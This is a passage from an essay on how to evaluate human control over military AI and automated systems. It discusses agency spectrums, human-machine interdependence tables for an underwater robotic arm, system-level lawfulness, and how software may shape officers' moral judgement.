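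Bode suggests a kind of measurement in which different ways of working with AI are placed on a line from human agency to machine agency. She recommends that armed forces map their practices on this line to see which way they are moving, but she gives no rule for placing them. The line also implies, again, that more machine agency means less human agency, since a practice can't move towards both ends. Yet Bode points out that software can let people search more data than they could ever read. An analyst who uses such software to answer her own questions may be able to do more because the machine does more.

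### What each depends on the other for

Engineers have their own version of the idea that humans and machines work as a unit. Johnson and colleagues suggest that designers list what the human and the machine need from each other, which they call interdependence, instead of asking how autonomous the machine is. Their example is a version of level 6 on the ten-level scale, and the table applies a shortened form of it to the underwater arm that picks up one of twelve objects.

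| Step | What the operator needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| List the objects | Whether it is available and working | A request, and news of conditions |
| Choose one | The list, a ranking and what affects the choice | A request, and her preferences |
| Grab it | Its reasons and how confident it is | Approval, and limits on what it may do |
| Report | What happened and how far it has got | What to report, when, how and to whom |

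Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, which make an action possible or impossible, from soft ones, which only help. The computer can't grab anything without approval, so its dependency on approval is hard. The operator's request for a report is a soft dependency, because the arm works without it.

The table helps a designer predict the effects of a change. Suppose she lets the computer go straight from listing the objects to choosing one. On the ten-level scale, this might just look like more automation. The table shows separately that the operator no longer decides when the computer may choose and no longer sees the options. The designer could then restore the list without making the computer wait for the operator's request.

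Johnson and colleagues say that interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power", but they support this with a worked example, not an experiment. The table contains no numbers, but a tester could add some by removing one item at a time and counting how often the arm picks up the wrong object. Suppose it does so in 5 of 100 dives normally, 6 when the computer hides its confidence rating and 25 when it hides the list. The designer would then know that the list matters far more than the rating, at least for this operator and these objects.

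One party can depend on another without being controlled by it, though. A hospital depends on the electricity company, but the company doesn't decide how doctors treat patients. The computer needs the operator's approval, which gives her power over the grab. It also needs information from her about conditions on the sea floor, which gives her some influence, but she might supply that information without knowing what the computer will do with it. The operator's reliance on the list weakens her control, because whoever filters the list limits her choice.

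An evaluator of human control should therefore check which way each dependency runs and whether it lets someone choose the outcome. Johnson and colleagues aim instead to help people and machines work well together, which a team could do while leaving its human members very little control.

### Is the human's part the wrong thing to measure?

Evaluators can meet the objections about predictability, judgement and missing people by measuring more things or asking about more people. But Smith's argument would make the human's part unimportant even if they measured it perfectly. He says the main question is whether a modern military as a whole stays within the law and copes when some of its parts fail. In his view, whether a part is human or a machine is "a secondary question", and so is who controls whom.

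This is a sensible priority for someone who mainly wants fewer unlawful attacks. If an automatic check prevented 99 of 100 unlawful strikes alone and 90 with a human who could overrule it, a measure of human control would score the worse arrangement higher. But even Smith's test requires some measurement of people. To judge whether the unit with the reviewer can cope when its automatic check breaks, someone has to know that she prevents only 20 unlawful strikes without it.

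The most radical objection is that machines shape what people want. Schwarz argues that these systems shape "our very ideas of what it means to exert moral agency". Effective control is easiest to measure when a tester knows which actions the person would want to stop. But if an officer has learned from the software which people look like threats, she may approve its mistakes because she now shares them. Even if she had plenty of time and a working veto, a test based on her own wishes would show no problem.

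A tester can use an outside standard instead of the officer's wishes. One is the law, although lawyers disagree about hard cases. Another is the judgement of officers with similar experience who have never used the software. Suppose these officers and the software's users review the same 200 proposed strikes, and the users approve 40 that most of the others refuse. This would be evidence that the software had changed its users' judgement, but the tester would still have to find out which group was right. The comparison is possible only while some officers still work without the software.
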